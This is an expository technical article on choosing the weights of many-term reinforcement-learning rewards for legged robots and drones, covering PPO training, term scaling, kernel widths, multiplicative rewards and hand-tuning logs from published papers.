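# Setting the weights of many-term robot rewards: hand tuning, curricula and automated search

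## What is a many-term robot reward, and what do its weights do?

A many-term robot reward is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour many times a second by adding up several measured quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The quantities are called reward terms, and the numbers are called weights. One term might measure the gap between the robot's speed and the speed its operator asked for, and another the effort in its motors. Engineers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error. The weights determine how much of one quantity the robot should give up to get more of another.

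### From reward to controller

The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's observations (joint angles, body velocity, the operator's command) and outputs actions. In most work on legged robots, these actions are target positions for the joints. Before training, the actions are close to random, and the resulting falls would break a real robot. Researchers therefore train in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the robot and the ground. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, report that one simulator running on graphics processors generates nearly a million steps of experience per second. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of robots on a single workstation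 graphics card and trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty minutes.

Training proceeds in episodes. An episode is one attempt by one simulated robot; for Rudin and colleagues it lasted at most 20 seconds and ended early if the robot fell. The simulator issues a reward r at every step, and training aims at the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

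G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is just below one. At the common setting of 0.99, with 50 steps per second, a reward two seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *RSL-RL*, a paper on a widely used robot-learning library, Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) call PPO a standard in the field for its robustness and simplicity, and list locomotion, manipulation, planning and navigation as common uses. In each round, the current policy drives all the simulated robots for a short stretch. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation the robots met. The algorithm then computes each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after that action than the critic had predicted. It changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely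 and the others less likely. Clipping limits this change, so that once an action has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the robots collected the data, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective. The program then discards the data and starts the next round.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) ran 8,192 robots for 24 steps per round, for up to 800 rounds. That is at most about 157 million steps, or 36 days of robot time.

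Nothing in this loop refers to walking. The only description of the task is the reward.

### The weighted sum

Ha and colleagues give the common form as a linear combination (some researchers multiply the terms instead):

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each rᵢ is a reward term and each wᵢ its weight. A term with a negative weight is a penalty.

Robot rewards have many terms because a reward for speed alone leaves open how the robot should move, and most ways of moving at the right speed are bad for the hardware or ugly to watch. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms. The main ones reward the robot for following the commanded velocity and penalise unwanted motion of the body. Penalties on joint torque, joint acceleration, changes of joint target and collisions encourage smoother, more natural movement. Another term encourages longer steps because they look better. Long sums like this are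 the norm in locomotion, but robots can learn some tasks with fewer terms. Schwarke and colleagues cite a robot that learned to open a door while balancing on two legs from a single yes-or-no reward, with the help of a bonus for exploring new situations.

The table below shows the weights that Sabatini and colleagues list for the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2, three dog-sized robots that all use the same weights. The paper is about an alternative to PPO, but it uses reward functions that earlier work designed for PPO.

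| Reward term | How the term is computed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity | Between 0 and 1; equals 1 when the robot matches the command | 1.5 |
| Turning rate | Between 0 and 1; equals 1 when the robot matches the command | 0.75 |
| Vertical velocity | Square of the body's up-and-down speed | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | Sum of squares | −0.05 |
| Joint torque | Sum of squares over the joints | −0.0002 |
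| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares over the joints | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | Squared change in the action from one step to the next | −0.01 |
| Feet air time | A statistic of how long the feet stay off the ground | 0.01 |

This list of eight weights is short; the same paper has 13 for the humanoid H1 and 18 for the humanoid G1. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) kept seven of the eight weights when they trained the Go1 and Go2 on flat ground, but they set the weight for feet air time to 0.25 and added a penalty of −2.5 on a tilted body. Their tasks come ready-made with Isaac Lab, the simulation framework that both groups used.

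### Weight and contribution

In the table, the weight on joint acceleration is 800 times smaller than the weight on torque and eight million times smaller than the weight on vertical velocity. These ratios don't show how much each term matters, because a weight multiplies a raw measurement, and raw measurements come in very different sizes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the robot's twelve joints exerts a torque of 10 N·m and accelerates at 200 rad/s². The squared torques sum to 12 × 10² = 1,200, and multiplying by the weight of −0.0002 gives −0.24. The squared accelerations sum to 12 × 200² = 480,000, and multiplying by the weight of −0.00000025 gives −0.12. The weights differ by a factor of 800, but the terms' contributions, meaning the amounts they add to the reward, differ only by a factor of two.

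Much of this comes from units, which the published table omits. Measuring joint acceleration in degrees instead of radians would increase the sum of squares about 3,300-fold, and the weight would have to shrink by the same factor to keep the reward unchanged. The term with the largest weight can also make one of the smaller contributions to the reward. *BarlowWalk* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 terms for a two-legged robot, with weights from −20 down to −0.00000025. The −20 multiplies the squared difference between a foot's height and a target of 0.1, presumably in metres. A foot that is 5 cm off target lowers the reward by 0.05. Perfect tracking of the commanded velocity, which has a weight of 5, adds a hundred times that amount.

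Contributions let us read the weights as exchange rates. Suppose the A1 again tracks its command perfectly and collects the full 1.5. If the policy could halve its joint torques from 10 to 5 N·m, the torque penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, a gain of 0.18 per step. With the formula that Sabatini and colleagues use for the velocity term, a tracking error of about 0.18 m/s would cancel this gain. So under these weights, all else equal, a robot that runs 0.1 m/s off its command at half the torque scores better than one that runs on command at full torque. Choosing the torque weight sets this trade-off, even if the designer never calculates it. Doubling the weight, for example, raises the break-even error to about 0.26 m/s.

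Reward terms that contribute a lot can crowd out those that contribute little. Affonso and colleagues noticed that their ordinary PPO policy for the Go1 followed velocity commands to the detriment of motion quality, which they attributed to velocity tracking being the largest component of the reward. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the weights.

However, a large contribution doesn't affect what the robot learns if it is the same whatever the robot does. Standing up takes torque, so every gait incurs that part of the penalty. PPO learns from differences between what happened and what the critic predicted, so a fixed penalty has no effect once the critic has learned to predict it. The average contribution is a good first check on a weight, but it is more useful to measure how much the contribution changes between one way of moving and another.

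### Ratios and absolute scale

In theory, doubling every weight doesn't change which policy has the highest return, because it doubles the return of every policy.

In practice the size of the learning step might change, because PPO's updates depend on the size of the advantages. Most implementations deal with this by normalising them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the formula:

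Ã = (A − μ) / (σ + ε)

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of data, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies A, μ and σ by ten, provided the critic's predictions have grown by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the policy update stays the same. The engineer therefore chooses only the ratios between the weights, which leaves eleven free choices for a reward with twelve weights.

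For a given policy, the total advantage is a weighted sum of one advantage per term, and the whole sum is divided by σ. Raising one weight usually makes the total more variable, which increases σ and reduces the normalised share of every other term. Tripling the torque penalty may therefore also weaken the velocity reward, even though the velocity weight hasn't changed.

Normalisation never fully cancels the scale of the reward, because PPO also trains a critic, which has to predict returns in their original units. *Muesli* (2021), which describes a learning algorithm for video games, reports that normalisation makes its policy insensitive to the reward's scale, but that its losses for predicted rewards and values can remain sensitive to it.

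The best evidence that this matters for PPO comes from *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020). On three simulated walking and hopping tasks, multiplying all rewards by a suitable constant more than doubled the average reward that PPO reached. The paper hypothesizes that when rewards are much larger than the values an untrained critic produces, the advantages become erratic early in training. Its plots of early advantages fit this explanation, but it leaves open whether a better starting point for the critic would remove the effect.

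Absolute scale also matters because the training code limits the size of rewards and gradients. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that the standard PPO code clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. If the raw reward were clipped to the wider range, a penalty of 200 for falling over would count as 10. The same code caps the overall size of the gradient, the signal that changes the networks. If one cap covers the policy and critic together, very large critic errors can make up most of the gradient and leave the policy with small updates.

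In the experiments of *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, normalisation improved PPO on some tasks and made it worse on others. The intuition for using it, given in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that it should make updates invariant to the scale of the reward and so save some tuning of the learning rate. Implementations also differ in whether they compute μ and σ over the whole batch or over small chunks of it, which give noisier values. The working rule for tuning weights with PPO is to think about the ratios between them and keep the total reward within the range that the code and the critic can handle.

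### Total reward and task metrics

Changing the weights changes how the reward is calculated, so two sets of weights cannot be compared by training a policy with each and seeing which one collects more reward.

If we halve the torque weight in the earlier example of a robot with 10 N·m in every joint, and leave the policy alone, the penalty drops from 0.24 to 0.12 per step. Over a 20-second episode of 1,000 steps, the total reward rises by 120 points, even though the joints move exactly as before. A search program that looked for the weights with the highest total reward would therefore drive every penalty weight to zero, and its score would rise even if the robot moved no better.

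A fair comparison of policies trained with different weights needs a task metric, a measure of success that does not involve the weights. Examples are average velocity error and the share of runs that end in a fall. Rudin and colleagues used another when they tested their finished policy. They sent robots over stairs, slopes and obstacles with a forward command of 0.75 m/s and counted how many succeeded as the terrain got harder.

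Total reward is a valid score as long as the reward and the task both stay fixed, which can take some care. To compare different numbers of parallel robots by total reward, Rudin and colleagues first had to switch off the mechanism that moved successful robots to harder terrain, because better policies ended up on harder terrain and collected less reward there.

A high total reward also does not guarantee good movement, even under one fixed set of weights. Sabatini and colleagues report that for some tasks, notably walking with the G1 humanoid, high final rewards did not always go with natural motion. A task metric can miss poor movement too. Velocity error, for example, does not measure joint shaking, so a useful comparison normally requires several metrics and often a look at the video.

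Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different policies if they start from different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the initial network and all the random events that follow. Rudin and colleagues averaged over five runs for each configuration when they compared numbers of robots, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* used ten. The seed's effect also depends on the algorithm. When Sabatini and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO, they saw more variation between seeds with soft actor-critic. If one run with a new torque weight beats one run with the old weight by a few per cent, the difference may be due entirely to the seed.

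### The number of possible settings

Even with a task metric and enough seeds, trying every combination of weights is impractical. A reward with 12 weights and five possible values for each has 5¹², or 244,140,625, combinations.

Rudin and colleagues needed roughly four minutes per run for flat ground. At that speed, a single graphics card would take about 1,860 years to try all these combinations with one seed each, or 9,300 years with five. Since mainly the ratios between weights matter, one could fix the first weight and vary the other eleven, which would cut the single-seed time to about 370 years. A thousand graphics cards could then finish the search for one robot on flat ground in under five months.

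If each level is double the one before, five levels span only a 16-fold range, while the weights in the table for the A1 span a range of eight million. An engineer who first measures the typical size of each term can centre the levels on sensible contributions. The 16-fold range then has a fair chance of containing a good value, although the number of combinations stays the same.

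## How does the form of a term change what its weight means?

The count of 244,140,625 combinations assumed that each reward term has one number to choose. Many terms have a second number inside the formula, which determines what a given weight does, and some rewards have another number that acts on all the penalties at once. Trying five values for the inner number in each of two velocity terms would multiply the count by 25, to about six billion.

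### Squared penalties and exponential kernels

Most terms in a robot reward have one of two shapes. For a quantity that the robot should keep small, such as joint torque, designers usually choose a squared penalty, −w·e². For a quantity that should match a target, such as the commanded velocity, they usually choose an exponential kernel:

w · exp(−e²/s²)

Here e is the error and s is the kernel width. For the A1, the two velocity terms are kernels and most of the others are squared penalties, so the column of weights mixes two kinds of number.

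A squared penalty has no lower limit. A kernel always lies between 0 and w, however badly the robot does. The slopes differ as well. The slope is the change in reward for a small change in error, and for a squared penalty it is 2we, which keeps growing with the error. For a kernel it is

(2we/s²) · exp(−e²/s²)

which is zero at zero error, peaks at e = s/√2 and then dies away. The table gives both shapes for a weight of 1, with slopes in reward per m/s.

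| Velocity error | Squared penalty (slope) | Kernel, s² = 0.25 (slope) | Kernel, s² = 0.05 (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | −0.01 (0.2) | 0.96 (0.77) | 0.82 (3.3) |
| 0.25 m/s | −0.06 (0.5) | 0.78 (1.6) | 0.29 (2.9) |
| 0.5 m/s | −0.25 (1.0) | 0.37 (1.5) | 0.007 (0.13) |
| 1.0 m/s | −1.00 (2.0) | 0.02 (0.15) | about 0 (about 0) |

At an error of 0.5 m/s, the wider kernel has a value of 0.37 and most of its peak slope, while the narrower one has a value of 0.007 and is nearly flat. At 0.1 m/s, the narrower kernel is about four times as steep as the wider one. A narrow kernel therefore reduces the reward sharply for small errors near the target but gives almost no guidance when the robot is far off.

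PPO does not compute these slopes, but where the curve is flat, different actions earn nearly equal rewards, and noise from the other terms can hide the difference.

In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) calculates that the kernel's slope, which guides learning, falls to 30% of its peak when e² reaches 2.5 times s², and to 3.5% at five times s². Chen trained a simulated G1 humanoid to copy 40 motion-capture recordings. The policy output corrections to the recorded joint positions, so training began with small errors, where the kernels are steep. When the policy did not start from the recorded positions, training needed 23% more iterations to reach a set level of return, averaged over three seeds. This supports the argument only indirectly, because Chen did not vary the kernel width. Unlike PPO, the method also computes gradients through a learned model of the robot, so it uses the slope of the reward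 itself.

Another remedy is to combine the two shapes. *HuMBLE* (2026), also on humanoids that copy human motion, uses both an exponential kernel and a quadratic penalty in each tracking term, so that large errors still affect the reward. This adds two coefficients, which the paper sets to 5 and 10 for every tracking term.

A drawback of a wide kernel is that it rewards a robot for doing nothing. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged Mini Cheetah with a velocity kernel of s² = 1 and a weight of 3. A robot that stands still under a command of 1 m/s collects 1.1 of the 3 points. With s² = 0.25 it would collect 0.05. Under the fastest command in the paper, 3.5 m/s, a robot that stands still collects practically nothing even with the wide kernel, but the kernel's slope there is practically zero too. To train the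 policy more effectively, Ji and colleagues started with forward commands of at most 1 m/s and widened the range during training. This probably also kept the errors small enough for the kernel to have a useful slope.

### Kernel width and weight together

For small errors, a kernel is almost the same as a constant minus a squared penalty:

w · exp(−e²/s²) ≈ w − (w/s²) · e²

Near the target, then, the term's effect depends on w/s². Sabatini and colleagues use s = 0.5, or s² = 0.25, for all seven of their robots and change only the weights. For forward and sideways velocity, w/s² is 4 for the ANYmal robots and both humanoids, and 6 for the A1, Go1 and Go2. Huang and colleagues use the same kernel width with a weight of 5 for their two-legged robot, which gives 20. Narrowing the A1's kernel to s² = 0.05 would raise its w/s² from 6 to 30 without changing its weight of 1.5.

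Changing the kernel's width also changes the exchange rates between terms. In the earlier example, a velocity error of 0.18 m/s cancelled the gain from halving the joint torques. With s² = 0.05, an error of only 0.08 m/s cancels it. A designer could restore the old break-even point by lowering the velocity weight from 1.5 to about 0.38, but this would also cut the reward for perfect tracking to 0.38, only a little more than the 0.24 that the robot loses to torque. The weight scales the whole curve, while the width changes where the curve is steep, so changing one cannot fully undo a change in the other. A weight that works well at one width therefore often works badly at another.

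Copying a width from a paper is error-prone because papers write the formula differently. Sabatini and colleagues divide the squared error by σ², while *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) divides it by σ. In *FLD* (2024), which trains robots on structured motions, σ multiplies the squared error, so a larger σ makes the kernel narrower. The velocity term in *FLD* has σ = 0.2. At an error of 0.5 m/s, the paper's formula gives 0.95. Dividing by σ instead would give 0.29, and dividing by σ² would give 0.002.

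Terms within one reward can also use different powers of the error. *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses exp(−3|e|) for linear velocity and exp(−3e²) for turning rate. Although the constant is the same, an error of 0.1 reduces the first term by 26% and the second by 3%. A kernel of the absolute error is steepest at zero error, so removing the last few centimetres per second of error still raises the reward noticeably. A kernel of the squared error is flat there, so small penalties elsewhere in the sum can easily outweigh the gain from removing the remaining error.

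Some methods change the width σ during training. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025) trains a humanoid on many motions and gives each motion its own set of σ values, with separate values for different body parts. It updates these values with a moving average as training proceeds. The weights stay fixed, but the reward lost to a small error changes throughout training and from one motion to the next.

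### Normalisation

Normalising a term means rescaling it so that its size no longer depends on something incidental, such as how often the controller runs. Dividing a term by a constant and adjusting its weight to match is like changing units, so for one robot with one set-up it only makes the weights easier to read. Normalisation has other effects when the set-up changes or when the divisor changes during training.

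The control time step Δt, the time between two actions, is a common multiplier. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) multiply their running costs by Δt because they care about the total over time. A term worth 1 per step adds up to 50 per second at 50 steps per second, and to 100 at 100 steps per second. Multiplied by Δt, both totals are 1 per second.

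Multiplying every term by the time step Δt leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, but exempting a one-off event such as a fall changes them. Sabatini and colleagues give the two humanoids a weight of −200 for a fall and 1.0 for velocity tracking, with a time step of 0.02 s. If the training code multiplies both terms by Δt, or neither, one fall cancels 200 steps (4 seconds) of perfect tracking. If it multiplies only the tracking term, one fall cancels 10,000 steps (200 seconds). Anyone reusing a published fall penalty therefore needs to know which terms the code multiplies by Δt.

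Multiplying by Δt also fails to correct terms that are differences between steps, such as the action rate. Suppose the controller runs twice as fast and the motion stays the same. Each step then changes the action by half as much, so the squared change is a quarter as large. With twice as many steps, the penalty per second halves, and multiplying by Δt reduces it to a quarter of its original value. Dividing the change by Δt before squaring, then multiplying by Δt, avoids this. The discount factor needs its own correction, since 0.99 per step covers half as much time at 100 steps per second as at 50.

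Two published weights show how much such conventions can change the numbers. Ji and colleagues give a weight of −0.02 to a term they call joint acceleration, which is 80,000 times the −0.00000025 that Sabatini and colleagues give theirs. But Ji and colleagues' term is the squared change in joint speed from one step to the next, and their policy runs at 100 steps per second. Assuming that these are policy steps, the change is the acceleration times 0.01 s, so the weight per unit of squared acceleration is −0.000002. That is 8 times Sabatini and colleagues' weight, before counting a further constant that Ji and colleagues apply to all penalties.

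Designers can also divide a measurement by a physical limit. Hwangbo and colleagues report a maximum torque of 40 N·m for ANYmal's joints. If we divide each torque by 40 before squaring it, Sabatini's ANYmal weight of −0.00001 becomes −0.016, which is the penalty per step for one joint at its limit. Twelve joints at their limits would receive a total penalty of 0.19, compared with a reward of 1.0 for perfect velocity tracking. Dividing torque by body mass has a similar purpose when one reward is used for robots of different mass.

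Dividing terms by running statistics changes their effective weights during training, because the divisors change. Suppose the code divides each term by its recent standard deviation. For the torque penalty, this might be 0.1 early on and 0.02 later, when all the robots walk in much the same way. The effective torque weight then rises fivefold, although nobody has changed the weight itself. If the code divides the total reward by one running number, all the effective weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. *HuMBLE* instead scales each tracking error according to the motion that the robot is copying, so that a given weight means roughly the same for a slow walk as for a fast kick.

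### Keeping the total above zero

The bounds of a term affect whether a robot tries to stay upright. Suppose the velocity term is a squared penalty with a weight of 1, and an untrained robot misses its command by 1 m/s, so it loses 1 point per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright with this error has a long-run return of about −100. If a fall loses 10 points and ends the episode, the robot scores higher by falling. Hwangbo and colleagues met this problem when they used an ordinary distance as the penalty, and replaced it with a bounded, bell-shaped kernel. They used a logistic curve but consider a Gaussian and several others equally suitable, though they give no figures for the comparison.

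They also left the cost of a fall at 1 and tuned everything else around it, on the grounds that only the ratios matter.

Even with a bounded tracking term, penalties for torque and jerky motion can pull the total reward below zero. One blunt fix is to clip the total at zero, so the robot never receives a negative reward. With a task reward of 1 and penalties of −2, the sum is −1 and the robot receives 0. If it improves its penalties to −1.2, it still receives 0. The weights have no effect on a step's reward while the sum is negative, but they work as usual once the penalties are smaller than the task reward.

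With clipping, the overall size of the penalties also affects whether smoother motion raises the reward. If a designer doubles all the penalties to get smoother motion, more of early training may fall in the clipped region, where smoother motion makes no difference to the reward. A penalty for falling has to be added after the clip, or clipping can remove its effect along with that of the other penalties.

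### Multiplying penalties instead of adding them

Ji and colleagues keep the total positive without a flat region. They add up the positive terms (velocity, turning rate and foot timing) and the penalties separately, and then combine them:

r = r_pos · exp(0.2 · r_neg)

Their reason, as above, is that the reward stays positive, which discourages the policy from ending the episode early. The robot also loses 10 points when any part other than a knee or foot touches the ground. Margolis and Agrawal adopted their reward form, with a constant of 0.02 instead of 0.2. They were concerned that a robot might abandon its task when the penalties overwhelm the task reward.

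With a task reward of 1, penalties totalling −2 and a constant of 0.2, the product is 1 × exp(0.2 × −2) = 0.67, while the plain sum is −1. Halving the penalties raises the product by only 0.15, to 0.82, but raises the sum by 1, to 0.

The reward is r = T · exp(cP), where T is the task reward, P is the summed penalties and c is the constant. A small improvement in P raises the reward by c·r times that improvement, so the effective weight of every penalty is its listed weight times c times the current reward. A robot that tracks badly has a small r and loses little by moving roughly, but it loses more for the same motion as its tracking improves. With Ji's torque weight of −0.0006, twelve joints at 10 N·m add −0.72 to the penalties and cut the reward by 13%. That is a loss of 0.80 for a robot that tracks perfectly and collects 6 points, and 0.13 for one that collects 1 point. In a plain sum,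 both would lose 0.72.

The meaning of the task weights changes more. Doubling all of them makes the penalties half as important in a plain sum, but in a product it doubles every policy's reward and leaves the policies' order unchanged, apart from any fixed penalty for falling. Raising Ji's two velocity weights from 3 to 6 and doubling the foot-timing weight would therefore not make the robot spend more torque on following its command. That would require changing the penalty weights or c. Since c multiplies every penalty, penalty weights from one such reward are meaningless in another without the value of c.

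Margolis and Agrawal, for instance, list a torque weight of −0.00002, which gives a penalty of 0.024 in the same example. Multiplied by 0.02, this penalty lowers the reward by about 0.05%. The penalties would have to sum to −20 to lower the reward by a third, as in the example with −2. So either the penalties have very little effect in this controller, or the code applies another factor that the paper leaves out. Margolis and Agrawal released their code, and it would be wise to check the table against it before reusing the weights.

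### Products of tracking terms

Tracking terms can also be multiplied by one another. The product of two kernels is a single kernel of the combined error:

exp(−e₁²/s₁²) · exp(−e₂²/s₂²) = exp(−(e₁²/s₁² + e₂²/s₂²))

When a reward multiplies two kernels, a weight in front of either one only rescales the whole product, so it cannot make one target matter more than the other. The designer has to do that by changing the widths or raising a kernel to a power. These are equivalent, because raising a kernel to the power p divides its squared width, s², by p. In a product, the designer therefore makes one choice for each kernel instead of choosing a weight and a width separately, as in a sum.

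In any product, one low factor shrinks the gain from improving the others. Suppose a robot has five tracking terms, four at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Improving one of the good terms to 1.0 raises the average of the five by 0.02, whatever the fifth term is, but it raises the product by only 0.007. If the fifth term were also 0.9, the product would rise by 0.066, nine times as much. Large penalties likewise shrink the gain from improving a task reward. With penalties of −20 and c = 0.2, doubling the task reward from 1 to 2 adds only 0.018 to the total reward.

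PPO's advantage normalisation can enlarge small differences when they are small for every robot in the batch. It helps much less when a few robots collect far higher rewards, because those robots determine the scale. A smaller c keeps more of the early behaviour in a range where improvement noticeably raises the reward, but it weakens the penalties later, so choosing c is much like choosing a kernel width.

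A factor can also depend on something the policy does not control. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) multiplies the main tracking terms by a factor that stays near 1 while the recorded motion is well balanced and drops when it is unstable. This gives the robot more freedom to keep its balance where copying the motion exactly might make it fall. The robot can't raise its reward by manipulating the factor, because the factor comes from the recording, but the effective tracking weights still change from moment to moment.

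Some of the evidence on whether products train better than sums comes from small drones. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier reward that was a plain sum of five terms. One term, close to the potential-based kind, rewarded the reduction in error since the last step. Another offered up to 1,000 points for low motor use while on target, and a third multiplied any attempt to drive a motor past its maximum by −1,000,000,000. Exceeding the maximum by one millionth therefore cancelled the entire 1,000-point bonus. A weight that large acts as a ban rather than a trade-off. In a product, the same penalty could at most cancel the task reward.

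Mysore and colleagues found that small changes to the network or the simulator made training with this sum fail, and that only one of dozens of trained controllers had been controllable on the real drone. They blame an over-engineered reward. Their own controllers flew reliably, but the team had also changed the observations and training commands, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.

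*Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023), also on flight control, more directly compares multiplied criteria with a weighted sum, whose weights were chosen after an extensive search. Six controllers were trained independently for each method. The products gave comparable or better tracking error, motor acceleration and motor use, with less variation between controllers and less tuning. Six runs are few for a claim about variation, and the criteria included parts of the training loss as well as reward terms. The result makes products worth trying on a legged robot, where having many penalties makes it more likely that one bad term will hide the rest.

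## How do people tune the weights by hand?

Whether a reward adds its terms or multiplies them, someone has to pick the numbers that set each term's influence. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% reported doing this by trial and error. For a walking robot, each trial means completing a full training run, watching how the robot moves, and deciding which number to change.

### From a published table to the first change

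An engineer who starts from the weights of a similar robot doesn't have to find the right order of magnitude for every term. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) lists 19 reward terms for the Unitree Go1, and the real robot walked on gravel, sand and slopes with the trained policy. A training run took about three hours on a single graphics card, so an engineer with the same equipment could try at most eight sets of weights a day.

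A printed table can contain mistakes, so it is worth checking before use. The foot-clearance term in this one has a weight of 5 and is meant to make the robot lift its feet to a height of 0.08, presumably in metres. The printed formula is exp(−Σ(h − 0.08)), where h is the height of a foot and the sum runs over all four feet. This equals 1 when every foot is at the target height and 1.38 when every foot is on the ground, so copying it literally would reward the robot for dragging its feet. The code presumably squares each difference or takes its absolute value.

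After the first run, the engineer watches rollouts under many commands, because some faults appear only under a few of them. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, saw the robot's calves scrape the ground when it walked backwards.

The designer then compares the fault with the training log, which can list each term's contribution separately. Suppose a robot drags its feet, and a better gait would raise its air-time term by 0.2 before weighting. With the weight of 0.01 that Sabatini and colleagues use for the Go1, the better gait would add 0.002 to the reward, which almost any penalty could cancel. With the 0.25 that Affonso and colleagues use for the same robot, it would add 0.05. If a fault is visible but the contribution of the term meant to correct it is near zero, this suggests that the weight is too small or that the term measures something other than the fault.

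If a penalty's contribution is already large, raising its weight may be the wrong fix. Part of the penalty may be unavoidable, such as the part for the torque needed to stand up. The robot may also lose more reward in another term by avoiding the penalty, in which case it is worth identifying that term before changing the weight.

Average contributions can also hide rare faults. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's earlier runs, the robot reached a joint limit for a single time step, so they added a penalty with a weight of −100 to prevent this. Their policy acts 50 times a second, so even with that weight, one such step every 20 seconds lowers the average reward by only 0.1 per step.

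To name the fault, the engineer turns an impression into a quantity that the simulator can measure. "Heavy-footed" might become the force on each foot, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalise to soften contact and lower the risk of damage. If no existing term measures the fault, the engineer adds one. Adding terms to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it is also common in work on autonomous driving, according to one review.

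### A repair, run by run

Papers usually print only the final weights, but *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) records a whole tuning session on a simulated toy task. The robot had to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. The reward began with two terms, forward velocity (weight 0.3) and torque (weight 0.00004). With the first policy, the robot made contact too often with parts other than its feet, its feet slipped, and it did not trot.

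The engineer dealt with these one at a time. In the table, the velocity reward should be high and the other three measures should be low.

| Run | Change to the penalty weights | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Body contact: 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Body contact: 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
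| 3 | Body contact: 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Slip: 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Slip: 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Slip: 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Slip: 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Gait: 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | Gait: 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The engineer used runs 4 to 7 to fix the slip. A weight of 1 had no visible effect. A weight of 100 cut the slip from 1.28 to 0.17 m/s, but the engineer still found that too high. At 10,000 the slip was acceptable, but the velocity reward fell from 0.96 to 0.78, probably because the easiest way to stop slipping is to move less. The engineer then lowered the weight to 1,000 and accepted a slip of 0.09 m/s with a velocity reward of 0.92.

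Multiplying the weight by 100 until it is too large, then dividing it by ten, covers a wide range quickly. Smaller steps would have taken longer to show any effect. The log contains measures of behaviour but not how much each term contributed to the reward. If it had included these contributions, the engineer might have seen before run 4 that a weight of 1 was far too small to matter.

The table gives one number per setting, with no spread over seeds. The drop in slip from 1.28 to 0.17 is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 1.23 and 1.28 could easily be.

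### When weights interact

Several changes in this log affected measures that the engineer wasn't working on. Raising the body-contact weight from 1 to 100 nearly eliminated body contact, but foot slip more than doubled. Adding the gait penalty raised foot slip from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s after the engineer had settled on a slip weight of 1,000. That weight was a good choice for a reward without a gait term, but the engineer might have chosen differently with the term in place.

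Tuning one weight at a time can also miss a fix that requires changing two together. Suppose that lifting its feet higher would earn a robot 0.20 per step from a foot-clearance term but add 0.30 in penalties for jerky motion. The robot keeps its feet low. Raising the clearance weight by 40% increases the gain to 0.28, still less than the added penalties. If the engineer undoes this and cuts the motion penalties by 20% instead, they fall to 0.24, still more than the original gain of 0.20. The robot keeps its feet low after each change, so neither weight seems to matter. With both changes together, the gain of 0.28 exceeds the penalties of 0.24, and the robot lifts its feet higher.

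Testing every pair of weights would find such cases, but a reward with 19 terms has 171 pairs, which is too many to test. With only one seed per setting, the test would need one baseline run, 19 runs with one weight changed and 171 runs with two changed. At three hours each, these 191 runs would take about 24 days.

An engineer who changes many weights at once can't tell which change helped. A workable compromise is to change one weight, or two that probably oppose each other, and to measure every earlier fault again after each run. Kim and colleagues' engineer could see the slip return in run 8 only because the log still included it.

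Earlier repairs can also disappear if the engineer continues training the old policy on the new reward instead of starting again. *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (Xie, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes an example with Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall. Cassie could step in place, but its pelvis shook, both in simulation and on hardware. The researchers wrote a new reward, half for keeping the pelvis from rotating and half for matching the desired velocity, which was zero. After further training on this reward, the robot stood still, because standing still satisfied both halves and neither half rewarded stepping.

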